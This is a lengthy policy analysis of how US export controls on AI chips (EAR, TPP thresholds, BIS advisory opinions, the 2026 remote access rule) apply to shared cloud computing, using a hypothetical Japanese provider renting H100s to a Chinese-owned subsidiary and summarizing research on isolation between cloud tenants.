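# Export controls and shared cloud computing: why rules about where a chip is miss who uses it, and what could replace them

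## What do export controls cover, and what does a cloud provider rent out?

Export controls require companies to get a government's permission before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on civilian items and on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since October 2022, the EAR have restricted sales of the chips used to train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models, chiefly to keep those chips from China.

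Cloud computing is the renting of computers over a network. Instead of buying a thousand AI chips it needs for three months, a company can open an account with a provider, which owns the chips and keeps them in a data centre, and send its programs there to run. Brookings' *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing* described an "inherent tension" between the cloud, whose point is that nobody has to track where data moves, and export rules, which largely restrict such movements. The mismatch is greater with AI chips, because the restricted chips stay in the data centre and the customer's work travels to them.

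### When a shipment needs a licence

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, covers everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is now, and some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. An item can be "subject to the EAR" without needing a licence, and most trade under the EAR needs none.

The foreign-made goods are important for AI. Nvidia, an American company, designs the H100, a widely used AI chip, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip powerful enough to count as an AI chip falls under the EAR anywhere in the world if it, or the plant that made it, is the direct product of listed US technology or software. Advanced chip plants everywhere depend on American tools, so an H100 shipped from Taiwan to Japan is subject to US law even if it never enters the United States.

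Part 734 also defines the events that can require a licence. An export is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, like the H100's shipment from Taiwan to Japan. An in-country transfer is "a change in end use or end user" within a single foreign country. For example, a Japanese company makes one when it sells a server to a firm across the street. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague, that also counts as an export to the colleague's country, called a "deemed export".

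Whether one of these events needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and what for.

Export controls start with the item, and BIS lists controlled items by code on its Commerce Control List. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Some hardware has its main listing elsewhere, for instance as encryption equipment, so BIS (2023) added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other entries to cover it. A "controlled AI chip" is a chip, or a server containing one, that needs a licence for some destinations or users under any of these entries.

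The EAR sort destination countries into lettered groups, listed in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*. Group D:5, which matters most here, consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules always name it separately. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), controlled AI chips now need a licence for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and since November 2026 also for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Japan is not in any of those three groups or among the five added countries.

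The buyer's identity can matter even when the destination is harmless. Since 17 November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply these chips to any company that is headquartered in D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) is headquartered there, even if the buyer operates elsewhere. Some companies doubted that this requirement still applied after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) reports that BIS issued guidance in May 2026 confirming that the older requirement still applied to overseas subsidiaries.

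Finally, export controls cover what a chip will be used for. A seller who knows that a chip will go into a supercomputer in China may need a licence even if the chip is too slow to count as an AI chip. Lawyers call this an end-use control. BIS's remote access rule of November 2026 is also an end-use control, and it concerns chips for data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries.

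A licence requirement allows exports that the government approves, though people often describe it as a ban. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank's brief on a bill in Congress, says that entry 3A090 "prohibits" exports of AI chips to China. That was close to true for a long time, because BIS reviewed applications for China under a presumption of denial. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed the policy for some chips. Sellers still have to apply for a licence to send China the Nvidia H200 and less advanced chips, but officials now judge those applications case by case, on certain conditions.

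### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, the EAR use a number called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so a plain count of operations would overstate the performance of a chip working on short numbers. Multiplying the count by the bit length roughly corrects for this.

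Nvidia lists the fastest version of the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The 8-bit speed, about 1,979 trillion, gives the same result when multiplied by 8. (Nvidia's advertising often shows speeds twice as high, but those assume a shortcut for data full of zeros, which the EAR don't count.) A chip falls under 3A090 once its TPP reaches 4,800, and in some cases at lower values if it packs its processing power into a small area. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

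TPP also adds up across chips, so it can describe a whole data centre or one customer's share of it. A thousand H100s have a combined TPP of 15.8 million.

### What the provider sells

The usual definition of cloud computing comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another arm of the Commerce Department. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) describes it as on-demand network access to "a shared pool of configurable computing resources" that a provider can hand out and take back quickly. The pool is "multi-tenant", meaning that it serves many customers, and the provider reassigns machines among them as demand shifts. A customer generally doesn't know which machine its work is on, though it may be able to choose the country or the data centre. The provider meters each customer's use for billing.

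The provider separates customers in such a pool mostly through software, access rights and encryption, which is called logical separation. Several customers may share one physical machine.

Mell and Grance distinguished three things that a provider can sell, and the differences have turned out to matter to legislators:

- Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is raw processing, storage and networking. The customer installs whatever software it likes, down to the operating system. An AI company might rent 400 H100s, load its own data and training code, and take away a finished model.
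- Platform as a service (PaaS) puts more of the work on the provider, which supplies and runs the programming tools and the system beneath them. The customer brings its own application. For AI this can mean a managed service that trains a model on the customer's data.
- Software as a service (SaaS) is the use of the provider's own application, such as email in a web browser or a chatbot.

S. 3519, a Senate bill on remote access, uses NIST's definition of infrastructure as a service to define what it would cover. IAPS objects that this is too narrow, since a company that rents bare machines to train a model could train the same model on a managed platform. That seems right, because a government worried about the model has little reason to care whether the company or the cloud provider installed the operating system.

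A laboratory that buys a supercomputer for its own premises also operates it and runs its own calculations on it. In the terms of the EAR, the laboratory is the "purchaser", the "ultimate consignee" (the final recipient of the goods) and the "end-user", so if BIS stops the shipment, it also stops the calculations. In a cloud data centre, the provider is the purchaser and the consignee, but the calculations belong to customers who may be in other countries and may have signed up long after the chips arrived. Whether those customers are end users hardly mattered for years, because BIS had taken the view in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

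Export controls run into difficulty whenever the holder of a chip and its user are different organisations, even if the hardware isn't shared. Mell and Grance's categories include the private cloud, which serves a single organisation but may be owned and housed by others. A restricted company could therefore rent every chip in a data centre, without sharing any of them, and never have received an export. When many customers share the same hardware, it also becomes harder to work out who the users are.

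### Why the user matters

BIS has justified its chip controls by what people might compute with them. In 2023 it cited weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance, and argued that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of all three. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives a similar list and adds cyber-espionage, "targeted cyber-disruption" and disinformation.

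These are computation-based risks, meaning the harm comes from what someone computes, regardless of who holds the hardware. Examples include training a model for military use, simulating a weapon and running a cyber operation. In each case the product is information, which can leave the data centre over the same network that brought the job in. If a Chinese military contractor trained a targeting model on chips in Osaka, it could transfer the model to China without moving the chips.

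A rule about shipments deals with this kind of risk only indirectly, by controlling where chips go. This works well when owners do their own computing, but less well as more of them rent their machines out.

Selling a chip carries risks that renting it out does not. An owner can resell the chip, take it apart to study it, or keep using it after a dispute with the seller, whereas a cloud provider can cut a customer off. BIS also does not treat everything a Chinese company computes as a threat. The 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next. That exemption only makes sense if the purpose of a computation matters as well as the hardware.

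### Two sites in Japan

Take an invented Japanese provider with two data centres in Japan, each holding 1,000 H100s. A fast link joins them and the provider runs them as one pool, moving jobs to whichever site has room and keeping copies of data at both. It has four customers:

- A Japanese university rents chips for research. It could have bought the same chips without a US licence.
- The Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese company rents 400 chips at each site. Its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a seller would have needed a licence to supply it with even one H100.
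- A reseller rents chips in bulk and lets them out again to customers of its own. The provider does not know who they are.
- A US firm rents storage, where it keeps the design of a product that the EAR control. Nobody is worried about what this customer computes. The sensitive thing is the design itself, which now sits on disks in Japan next to other people's data.

Suppose the chips arrived in 2025. The H100 is a controlled AI chip, but the provider could lawfully receive the shipment without a licence because Japan was not a destination that needed one, the provider had no parent in a D:5 country, and running a commercial data centre was not a restricted end use. Some months later, the Chinese subsidiary opened its account and, without any chip moving, gained the use of 800 processors that nobody could have sold it without BIS's approval.

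The subsidiary has a TPP of 6.32 million (400 × 15,800) at each site, or 12.64 million in total. The remote access rule of November 2026 has a threshold of 12 million and, as Morrison Foerster explain, counts linked data centres together. The customer would be well under the limit with either site alone, but exceeds it because a cable links the two.

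## How do several customers share one machine?

The Chinese subsidiary in the example never touches a computer in either data centre. It places an order online, and the provider's software finds the chips and connects them. Nvidia's *Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, part of a guide for companies that build AI clouds, divides this work among several programs. At one of the two sites, an order for 400 chips would go roughly like this:

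1. The subsidiary logs in to the provider's control plane, the software through which customers order and manage what they rent. The control plane checks the login and the customer's quota, which is the most it may use at once.
2. A scheduler chooses the machines. Servers built around the H100 commonly hold eight chips, so the order takes 50 servers. The scheduler looks for free ones, preferably close together on the network.
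3. The provider's software tests the servers and checks their firmware, the built-in code that starts a machine. It then hands over either the physical servers themselves, which the trade calls bare metal, or virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and a controlling program called a hypervisor can run several of them on one server.
4. The network software joins the 50 servers into a private network. Other customers can't enter it, even though their traffic passes through the same switches.
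5. The storage software attaches disk space. Drives inside the servers hold data only for the length of the rental, and anything that has to last longer goes to a separate storage system that many customers use.
6. When the subsidiary gives the servers up, the provider wipes them and returns them to the pool.

Nvidia's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes software that cleans a server between customers. The software takes the server off the customer's network, erases its drives, checks that the machine will overwrite its memory, and compares the hardware with the inventory. If the drives fail to erase, the server stays out of the pool until someone fixes it. For virtual machines, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, similarly sets the memory to zero and resets every block of storage before another customer gets them.

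All this protects the previous customer from the next one. But someone who inspects the server afterwards can't learn from its drives who used it or what for, and has to rely on the provider's records.

The same process can span several buildings. Nvidia's *What is NICo?*, an introduction to the company's open-source program for managing physical servers, describes a controller at each site and a shared front end that can sit above several controllers. A similar system could run the Japanese provider's pool.

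### Sharing a chip

A provider can split an H100, which is a graphics processing unit (GPU), into as many as seven parts using a feature Nvidia calls Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). Each part has its own processors, its own memory and its own path between the two (Nvidia, 2024). The smallest part has about a seventh of the chip's processors and an eighth of its memory, and a customer's programs can use it as if it were a separate, smaller chip. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips can be split the same way, and Google Cloud's *Running multi-instance GPUs* lists the H100 and several later models among the chips its customers can split. If the Japanese provider split each of its 2,000 H100s into seven, it could serve 14,000 customers at once.

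A provider can also let customers take turns on a chip. Nvidia sells software that gives each customer's virtual machine a fixed portion of the chip's memory and switches the processors from one virtual machine to the next every few milliseconds. By default the customers compete for processor time, though the provider can set equal or fixed shares. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) lists Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr among the clouds that rent out GPUs this way. According to the paper, clouds at first offered only undivided GPUs, and many began sharing them to cut costs.

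A cruder version of turn-taking needs only a software setting. Nvidia's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* describes it for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, and cautions that it doesn't separate users' memory or stop one user's fault from affecting the others. According to AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS*, it works on every type of Nvidia machine that AWS rents out, but it suits programs that leave the chip mostly idle. Sharing a chip this way might be acceptable for colleagues who trust each other, but probably not for strangers.

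### Sharing a server

Eight customers can each have a whole GPU and still share a server. The hypervisor runs a virtual machine for each customer and attaches one GPU to it. The customers share the rest of the computer, including its ordinary processors, main memory and network connection.

How much of that customers actually share depends on the provider. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, the hypervisor on most types of virtual machine that AWS rents out through EC2 reserves whole processor cores and a fixed amount of memory for one customer for as long as the machine runs. Virtual machines of some sizes still share the last-level cache, a store of recently used data, but not at the same time. On the cheapest types, customers take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears what the previous customer left behind at each switch. Customers can also pay for a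 server of their own, an option that AWS's *Host and Instance Features* also describes.

Nvidia's *Workload Isolation* calls a server shared by several customers "inherently less secure" than a server with one, and advises providers to keep each server to a single customer where they can. It adds that virtual machines probably suit most customers, because bare metal costs more to set up and to clean. A provider can follow both pieces of advice by letting one customer fill a server with its own virtual machines.

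### Renting whole servers and clusters

A customer that rents whole servers doesn't share those machines with other customers, but its servers plug into the same network as theirs. Juniper, a maker of network equipment, describes a design in which each new customer gets its own routing instance, in effect a private switch inside each physical switch that its servers use. Nvidia puts part of the barrier between customers on a separate processor in each server. The provider controls that processor, and the customer does not.

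Customers also share the management software. Nvidia advertises its controller partly by saying that a single copy can manage all of a provider's customers, whereas older tools needed a copy for each. This saves a great deal of work, but it also puts one program in charge of every customer's servers.

In the least shared arrangement, one customer leases an entire cluster, including its servers and internal network, in a building where other companies do the same. The customer may run its own scheduler. It then shares little with the other tenants except the landlord, power, cooling and external network connections.

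### What a large training run shares

Large training runs generally take whole servers or clusters, mainly because hundreds of GPUs have to exchange intermediate results over fast links within and between servers. According to Nvidia's 2024 guide to chip partitioning, partitioned GPUs can't use direct links to each other, so a thousand slices would be a poor substitute for a few hundred whole chips. Nvidia also recommends keeping one customer to a server partly because the GPUs then work together most efficiently. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) notes that many clusters that run jobs from a queue reserve each GPU for one job until the reservation ends, however little of the chip the job uses. This evidence is about engineering and common practice, and nobody has counted the training runs, but a company that spends millions on training a model is unlikely to choose the slower arrangement.

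The phrase "shared hardware" is a little misleading for large training runs, where each chip normally has one user at a time. The customers share the building, the switches and the management software, and they use the same machines one after another. Two customers' programs can share a chip at the same time when they are running virtual desktops, small experiments or modest trained models.

That last kind of sharing, in which customers use the same machine at different times, is easy to overlook. The 50 servers that the subsidiary rents in April may be the ones the university used in March. Dozens of customers may use a chip over its life, but the shipping papers name only the company that bought it.

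Providers have good reason to move machines between customers, because fixed allocations waste a lot of capacity. *DeepShare* (2026) describes a week on a university cluster where 12 groups shared 219 GPUs under fixed monthly quotas. The GPUs' processors were busy only 19.8% of the time on average, yet jobs still had to wait because their group had reached its quota. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* found that half the jobs in its data used under 5% of the GPU's processors on average. An academic cluster isn't a commercial cloud, but *DeepShare* also cites studies of production clusters that found overall use of 25% to 52%.

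*Kant* (2025) describes a scheduler that lets customers draw on shared pools of GPUs up to their quotas. It kept about 93% of the GPUs allocated in one cluster used to run trained models. But an allocated GPU can sit idle while its customer prepares data or sleeps, so a high allocation rate does not mean high use.

Renting out whole servers can help with export controls. If each server has one customer at a time, the provider's records link it to a single account, and nobody has to work out which of several customers was using a chip. However, the account holder isn't always the user.

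### Customers of customers

Nvidia's *NCP Software Reference Guide* treats resellers like the one in the example as routine. It distinguishes the operator, which owns and runs the machines, from the tenant, which buys from the operator and may build its own services on top. The tenant's "end users" may be its employees or its paying customers.

Reselling takes no special equipment. A reseller orders servers like any other customer, installs its own hypervisor or copy of Kubernetes, and adds its own login page and billing. For *NVBleed* (2025), a security study, researchers rented one machine with four GPUs from Google Cloud and ran two virtual machines on it, each with two of the GPUs. The researchers played both customers themselves, but a business could rent the two halves to strangers, and Google would still have a record of only one customer.

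Suppose the reseller rents 80 H100s at each of the two Japanese sites and splits every chip into seven parts. It can then serve 1,120 customers at once, while the provider sees 20 servers and one account. Some of those customers may be resellers too. One could be a company that the provider would have turned away, and the provider's scheduler would show no difference.

A reseller can put several customers in one virtual machine and still follow Nvidia's isolation guidance, which requires each virtual machine to belong to exactly one tenant, because the reseller is the tenant. According to the guidance, the barriers between programs inside one virtual machine may be weaker than those between virtual machines, so the reseller's customers may get less protection from each other than the provider's own customers do. The provider can measure how hard the 20 servers are working, but the names of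 the people using them are stored on the reseller's computers.

### How well does the separation hold?

Logical separation protects customers from each other. It does not stop a customer from using its own rented chips for something harmful, so even perfect separation would not reduce the worry about the Chinese subsidiary. Separation matters much more to the US firm that stores its controlled design in the cloud.

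Researchers have been testing these barriers since at least 2009, when Thomas Ristenpart and colleagues showed in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* that a stranger could place a virtual machine on the same Amazon server as a chosen target and pick up signs of what the target was doing. This was a side-channel attack, which infers a secret from indirect evidence, such as how long an operation takes. AWS says that most such attacks on ordinary processors have relied on two customers sharing a core, and that it reserves cores to prevent this.

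GPUs have had less scrutiny, and recent studies have found leaks at every level of sharing short of the whole server.

Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Behind Bars*, tested chip partitions by running a target in one part of an H100 and an observer in another. The partitions stopped the standard kind of attack on a shared cache. But the observer could still identify which language model the target was running and estimate how much text went in and came out, because some of the target's activity affected the observer's part of the chip. Those amounts can hint at the topic. Nvidia intends partitions to support its confidential computing, which seals data off even from the provider, but it had not released the software for that combination, so the researchers couldn't test it.

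Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found two more leaks between partitions on Nvidia's GH200, which joins a GPU of the H100's generation to an ordinary processor. An observer could tell ten different programs apart with 94% accuracy and estimate how much text a language model had processed to within 4.6 tokens on average (a token is a word or part of one). Nvidia replied that it did not consider this a security issue because the leak was coarse and customers who don't trust each other don't share the fast link that connects the parts of the machine. The researchers answered that their attack doesn't depend on sharing that link.

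Taking turns on a chip also leaks information between customers. Jin and colleagues used one virtual machine to identify, with up to 91% accuracy, the web pages someone was viewing on a virtual desktop in another virtual machine on the same GPU. Nvidia decided this was not a bug, but said its newer designs would separate customers better.

A customer with its own GPU can sometimes still leak information to others on the same server. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) put an observer and a target on separate GPUs in one server. The target ran language models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The observer could rank the model's answers by length almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is exact). It could also tell whether the model had refused a request, scoring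 up to 0.955, where guessing scores 0.5, but only with models whose refusals are shorter than their answers.

These results depended on the target moving data steadily between its GPU and the server's main memory. A setup typical of commercial services, with traffic in bursts, leaked too little to be useful. The full attack failed on about a third of fresh runs. The signal almost vanished when the researchers gave the two customers memory attached to different processors, which a provider could do by changing how it places customers.

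These attacks exposed patterns, such as which program was running and how long its answers were, but none copied another customer's data or model. Each study also began with the attacker already on the same machine as the target, and getting there in a large cloud takes luck or effort.

More information can leak if a program on the target's side is deliberately helping. Nazaraliyev and colleagues passed about 8,500 bits per second between cooperating programs in separate partitions. At that speed, a 10-gigabyte model would take about 109 days to leak, and a program planted to leak it would probably have a faster way to send it out. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only 13 seconds, even at the 20 bits per second that Song and colleagues achieved between separate GPUs. Nvidia's term "coarse" therefore fairly describes what an outsider can pick up, but it is less reassuring if a program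 has been planted.

There is also good evidence that the software barriers can be strong. In June 2026, AWS released a small component of its hypervisor that controls all access to customers' virtual machines. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi reports a mathematical proof that no unauthorised party can read or alter a virtual machine's private data. The proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and assumes the hardware works correctly. So far the component runs on servers with Amazon's own Graviton5 processors. The proof wouldn't have caught the leaks in the GPU studies, because they arose in the hardware and in the GPUs' own software.

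A company that rents whole servers to train a model avoids all of these attacks, because each requires another customer on the same chip or in the same server. The company still depends on the network and the management software, which none of these GPU studies tested. A serious fault there could be far worse than a leak of answer lengths, since one controller may manage every customer's machines. Some of the protection also depends on the operator's settings. Nvidia's cleanup software can check that a returned server has the correct firmware before the next customer gets it, but the operator can turn that check off.

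## Is renting a chip an export?

When the Chinese subsidiary trains a model on its 800 chips in Japan, the chips do not move. Until November 2026, BIS generally did not treat this as an export of the chips. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, data centres could give remote access even to places where shipping the same hardware would have needed a licence.

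That position came from the EAR's definition of an export and from three letters that BIS wrote between 2009 and 2014, years before it first restricted AI chips. There were exceptions, mostly for weapons work, and by 2025 BIS was interpreting one part of its rules broadly enough to cover some AI training.

### The definition

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), the part of the EAR that defines the term, covers three kinds of event:

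- An item leaves the United States, whether by shipment, by electronic transmission or "in any manner".
- Someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person there, which is a deemed export.
- Someone in the United States transfers the registration, control or ownership of a spacecraft to a foreign person. (For some spacecraft this counts only if the person is from a D:5 country.)

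Suppose the chips are in Virginia and the customer is in Shanghai. The chips never leave the United States, so renting them out is not a shipment. The customer's results cross the border, and might need a licence if they are controlled technology, but they are a different item from the chips that calculated them. The rental is not a deemed export either, because the customer is abroad and gets to use the chips without learning how to make them.

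The spacecraft clause doesn't apply to servers, but it counts a change of control as an export even if nothing moves. Nobody can ship a satellite to its new owner once it is in orbit. Similarly, a foreign company can gain the use of a rented chip while the chip stays in its rack. An export therefore doesn't have to involve movement, and the EAR could in principle have had a similar clause for computers, although someone would have had to decide how much use amounts to control. Sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, say that BIS lacks any power to require licences for remote access.

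The chips in the example are in Japan, so the definition of a reexport matters more than the definition of an export. BIS's *§ 734.14* defines a reexport following the same pattern, and renting the chips doesn't move them between foreign countries either.

The remaining definition, in-country transfer, is the hardest to rule out because a new end user is enough, even if nothing moves. If the "end user" of a chip is whoever runs programs on it, the provider makes an in-country transfer every time it signs up a Japanese customer. If the end user is the company that has and operates the chip, the provider remains the end user and its customers are buying a service. For most of the period before 2026, BIS's letters pointed to the second reading.

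### What BIS told the cloud companies

BIS answers questions about the EAR in letters called advisory opinions. It sent its first one on cloud computing in January 2009, to an inquirer who described companies renting out computing capacity over the internet (BIS, 2009). The inquirer said such a company could not see which programs its customers ran.

BIS replied that renting out capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Sending the customer controlled software or non-public instructions would still be an export. Because the service itself was outside the EAR, the provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

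The inquirer also asked who was responsible when a customer took its results abroad. Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with the authority to decide to send an item out of the country. BIS reasoned that the customer is a principal party to the transaction because it gets the main benefit from the results, but that a customer outside the United States can't be the exporter. BIS said the provider would not normally be the exporter either, but did not say who would be.

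Another question concerned License Exception APP, which allowed companies to ship certain computers without individual licences. One condition was that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria must not use those computers, in person or remotely. So in 2009 BIS already had a rule about remote users. The inquirer argued that nobody could apply it in a cloud, where software sends each job to whichever machines are free and a provider can't tell whether a particular person has used a particular computer. BIS agreed. It kept the condition for computers whose users a provider could identify, and dropped it where customers might use several systems at once and "it is impossible to distinguish individual system access".

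This is probably the earliest case of multi-tenancy defeating an export rule about users. But the reasoning doesn't fit large AI training runs very well, because a provider that rents out whole servers knows which account has which machines. BIS had also warned that different facts from those in the inquiry might lead to different obligations. The broader answer, that renting out capacity is a service, does not depend on whether the provider can tell its machines apart.

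The second letter, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", dated 11 January 2011 in BIS's list of *Advisory Opinions*, dealt with the providers' own staff. A foreign engineer working for an American provider might be able to see controlled data that customers had stored. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that BIS concluded the provider needed no deemed export licence for such an engineer, because it was not the exporter of the customers' data.

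BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) considered online shops whose customers use a program on the seller's server instead of downloading it. The inquirer asked particularly about encryption software that some foreign governments could not receive without a licence. The opinion again concluded that no software had been exported. The foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, while the program stays on the server. A government that needed a licence to download the software could therefore use all of its functions over the internet without one.

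Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* disputed BIS's answer, pointing out that a foreign customer uses Adobe Photoshop in exactly the same way whether it runs on a US server or on the customer's own hard drive. This is a good objection if export controls are meant to limit what people can do, but BIS's answer makes more sense if they are meant to limit what people can keep, copy or take apart. Both aims apply to an AI chip, but the risks BIS cites for AI chips come mainly from what people do with them.

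Under the version of the EAR that BIS (2014) applied, American technology could be "released" to foreign nationals who merely looked at US equipment. In principle, a visitor to a server hall might therefore have triggered an export by looking at the machines, while a customer who ran programs there all year would not have.

Small technical details could matter too. National Law Review warned that some cloud services load software onto the customer's computer in the background to speed up the service, and that this counts as sending software even if the customer never asks for a download.

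### What was left to the customer

All three letters were mainly about the duties of providers. Nixon Peabody (2011), writing after the first two, observed that they covered only a limited range of situations and put the burden of compliance on the user. Kelley Drye's *Exporting into the Cloud* also criticised BIS for not addressing customers' own questions. An American company that saves a controlled design on a foreign server has exported it, and may need a licence, even if it did not know where the server was.

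This division of duties was reasonable for the problem people had in mind, because a customer knows when its design is secret and a provider with thousands of customers doesn't. Hogan Lovells suggested sorting cases by the locations of the servers and the user, because the EAR depend so heavily on where an item starts and where it ends up. But this advice was about the customer's data and hardly dealt with the hardware.

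With AI chips, the roles are reversed. The provider holds the controlled item, and BIS is worried about the customer. Leaving compliance to the Chinese subsidiary made little difference, because the subsidiary was not exporting the chips and had no licence to apply for. If its training data was harmless, it could use the chips without breaking any rule that applied to it.

### Services that were already restricted

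Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what "US persons" (including American citizens, permanent residents and companies) may do, and it covers services as well as goods. In the 2009 letter, BIS said this section applied to cloud providers even though their service was otherwise outside the EAR. Providers needed a licence if they knew their service would directly assist with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS later extended the section to cover support for certain foreign military-intelligence work.

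"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider can't defend itself by saying it wasn't certain. But knowledge still requires some grounds for suspicion, and the inquirer had described a business in which providers could not see what their customers were running.

The Treasury Department's sanctions can also forbid services to particular countries or people. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) reminded providers that the sanctions might apply even where BIS required nothing.

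Neither of these would have stopped the rental in the example. The Japanese provider is not a US person, although an American engineer on its staff would be. The subsidiary is not under sanctions, and the provider has no reason to think it works on weapons.

In May 2025, BIS (2025) issued a policy statement that it described as an update to its earlier advisory opinions. It named three activities that might need a licence:

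- Someone supplies AI chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.
- The end use or end user changes for chips that a provider already has, and the parties know that the new user will train models for such companies.
- A US person supports such training, for example by working on it under a contract.

The licence requirement also depended on knowing that the model would serve an end use or end user connected with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so a Chinese retailer could still rent chips to train a customer service model. The statement covered only training, not a company that rented chips to run a model it had trained elsewhere, although the older restrictions on weapons work might apply there.

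Even so, the second activity was a real change, because it meant that a provider might be transferring chips to a new end user by accepting a new customer, without moving them. This is hard to reconcile with the 2009 letter, in which BIS treated the customer as the buyer of a service. It is also unclear why the licence requirement should cover only weapons and intelligence uses if every new customer is a new end user. Since November 2023, any in-country transfer of controlled AI chips to a company with a Chinese ultimate parent had needed a licence, whatever their intended use. If accepting a customer counts as such a transfer, the provider would already have needed a licence to serve the subsidiary.

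BIS did not take the argument that far in 2025. It called its November 2026 remote access rule "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing controls didn't already cover ordinary rentals. But Morrison Foerster reports that the rule document also makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. The older rules are most naturally read as allowing such rentals unless the provider knew about a forbidden use. That was also the common view among lawyers, but it was never clearly tested.

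The 2025 statement had some practical force despite its narrow terms. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the statement was not a regulation but raised the standard of checking that BIS expected from companies. BIS also warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that might support these weapons or intelligence uses, even if the company had broken no rule. Listed companies generally cannot receive American items without a licence, so a Japanese provider that depends on Nvidia for its chips would have to take the warning seriously.

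### Which facts change when the customer changes?

The facts behind a licence decision are the item, place, recipient, use and quantity. For the two sites in Japan, they looked like this before and after the Chinese subsidiary opened its account:

| Fact | When the chips arrived | After the subsidiary signed up |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Nvidia H100, with a TPP of about 15,800 | The same |
| Place | Two data centres in Japan | The same |
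| Recipient | The Japanese provider | The same, but 800 chips now work for a company with a Chinese parent |
| Use | Commercial data centre | The same, but with new computations that the provider may be unable to see |
| Quantity | 2,000 chips | The same in total, but the subsidiary's share has gone from zero to 800 |

The first two facts do not change. An H100 has the same TPP whoever uses it, and the building stays in Japan. These facts are still useful for deciding whether the chips should be in Japan, but not for telling the university from the subsidiary, because both use the same kind of chip in the same rooms.

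The recipient is more complicated, because the licence requirement already took a company's ultimate parent into account. But under the usual reading of the rules, the seller only had to investigate who owned the buyer, and nobody had to investigate who owned the customers that later rented the chips.

In its guidance on the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, BIS acknowledged that different companies might own a data centre, guard it, own the computers, run the logical security and use the computing power. It decided that the owner of the computers should apply for authorisation. That's a sensible choice for tracking the hardware, but the owner may never run its own programs on it.

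The stated use of the chips, "commercial data centre", stays accurate, but it is too general to help because it describes only the provider's business. The risk depends on the individual jobs, which can change in an afternoon with no change to the hardware. If the subsidiary trained a shopping model in March and a military targeting model in April, the servers would look the same from outside. The provider would have to make further enquiries to find out, and before November 2026 it had little legal reason to.

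The 2,000 chips listed in the shipping papers are an upper limit on what all the customers can use at once, but the papers don't show how the customers divide them. If the university gave up 300 chips over the summer and the subsidiary took them, the subsidiary's share would rise to 1,100 while the provider's total stayed the same. The reseller's 160 chips might serve one company or a thousand. In some cases, the AI Diffusion Rule would have counted computing power against an allowance for the country that hosted it. This has the same weakness, because a country could stay within its allowance while one foreign customer rented most of the chips.

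A seller applies for an export licence before shipping the chips, so even a perfect investigation in 2025 could not have found a cloud customer who signed up in 2026.

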